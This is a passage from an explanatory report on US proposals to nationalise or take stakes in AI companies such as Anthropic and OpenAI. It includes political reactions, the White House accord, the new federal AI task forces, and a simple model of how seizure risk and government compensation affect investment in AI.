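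A fund like that would avoid much of the conflict of interest, but it would give the public a share of the money without any control over the AI. People who want the government to decide how companies develop or use powerful AI would need regulation or voting shares. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) makes a related objection from the left, arguing that employers use AI to cheapen labour and that public ownership would not change this. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports nationalization and would go further than Sanders.

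People close to the industry were just as divided. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, predicted full nationalisation within two years (The Next Web, 2026, *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*).

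### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the Trump administration relied mainly on companies to police themselves. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI, and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The force isn't a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, though its name suggests a national AI project.

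Clayton has given little sign that he wants a government takeover. He told CNBC in September that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, and compared the government's task to promoting both aviation and safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But he calls AI a national security issue, and Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him as saying "the risk of not being first is high". If American companies seemed about to lose to China, that view could become an argument for a state project.

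The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as coordinating law enforcement, protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation. The current policy seems to be that companies build AI while the state protects them. Attorney General Todd Blanche said development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

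Politics could change this. Engadget expects that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. They may also be more sympathetic to Sanders's proposal, but Trump could veto any resulting bill until his term ends in January 2029.

### How the prospect of a takeover affects investment

Investors who expect the government to seize a successful AI have less reason to pay for it. In the investment test, let q be the chance of a seizure after the project succeeds, and k the share of the lost income that the government pays in compensation. The project is then worth funding if

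p × s × V × L × (1 − q × (1 − k)) > C.

In the example with a one-year lead, the expected income is $16 billion and the cost is $10 billion. If the government would pay no compensation, a seizure risk above 37.5% makes the project unprofitable. If it would pay half the expected income, the risk would have to exceed 75%. If it would pay the full amount, the risk doesn't change the expected profit.

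The American constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and courts usually base this on the market price. That protects investors less than it seems to, because share prices fall as soon as people expect a seizure. The government also usually owes nothing when a rule only reduces a company's value.

Buying the companies at current prices would be very expensive. At its listing price, Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion, around 12 times the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho estimate for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A government that mostly wants control could get it much more cheaply through regulation or emergency orders. Investors are therefore less likely to lose their shares than to see the state limit what the company can sell.

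A public stake works like a partial seizure. If the government takes 5% of the income without paying, the lead the project needs to break even rises from seven and a half months to about eight. A 50% stake raises it to 15 months, so a project with a one-year lead would no longer be worth funding. The effect would be smaller if the government took existing shares once and investors believed it would never do so again. But investors would have good reason to doubt that, since a company that succeeded would be a more attractive target.

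Governments can also raise the return. With a lead of only four months, the example project has an expected income of about $5.3 billion, far below its cost. A government promise to spend another $6 billion on the AI if it worked would add $4.8 billion to the expected income, given the 80% chance of success, and the project would just cover its cost.

An expected rescue favours riskier projects. Suppose the government would repay half the cost of any project that failed. For the original project, with its 80% chance of success, this adds only $1 billion to the average profit. A project with a 40% chance of success and the same one-year lead would normally lose $2 billion on average, but the promise adds $3 billion and makes it profitable. For this kind of reason, Kalash wants governments to rule out automatic rescues, so that taxpayers don't bear the losses after private investors have taken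 the gains.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover in those circumstances. Whether this would encourage investment depends on whom the government pays. If it bought a failed company's shares for almost nothing but honoured its contracts, shareholders would lose their money while lenders and data-centre owners got theirs back. Lenders who expected this might finance AI more cheaply. Anthropic, which has some $895 billion of commitments, would benefit a great deal if lenders felt safe.

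So far the threat of government action hasn't stopped investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, three months after Trump's order, and $81 billion in November. Its prospectus had warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*), and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks. Anthropic's valuation still rose from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion. Sales grew so quickly over the same months that they could easily have offset the effect of a moderate fear of seizure on the valuation, but probably not the effect of a widespread belief that the government would seize the company.

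The threat could also change what companies build. Someone who believed Karp's forecast would fund tools that pay for themselves within two years and avoid long research projects and leases. Anthropic has signed computing contracts that run until 2045, so it evidently expects to stay in business much longer than two years.
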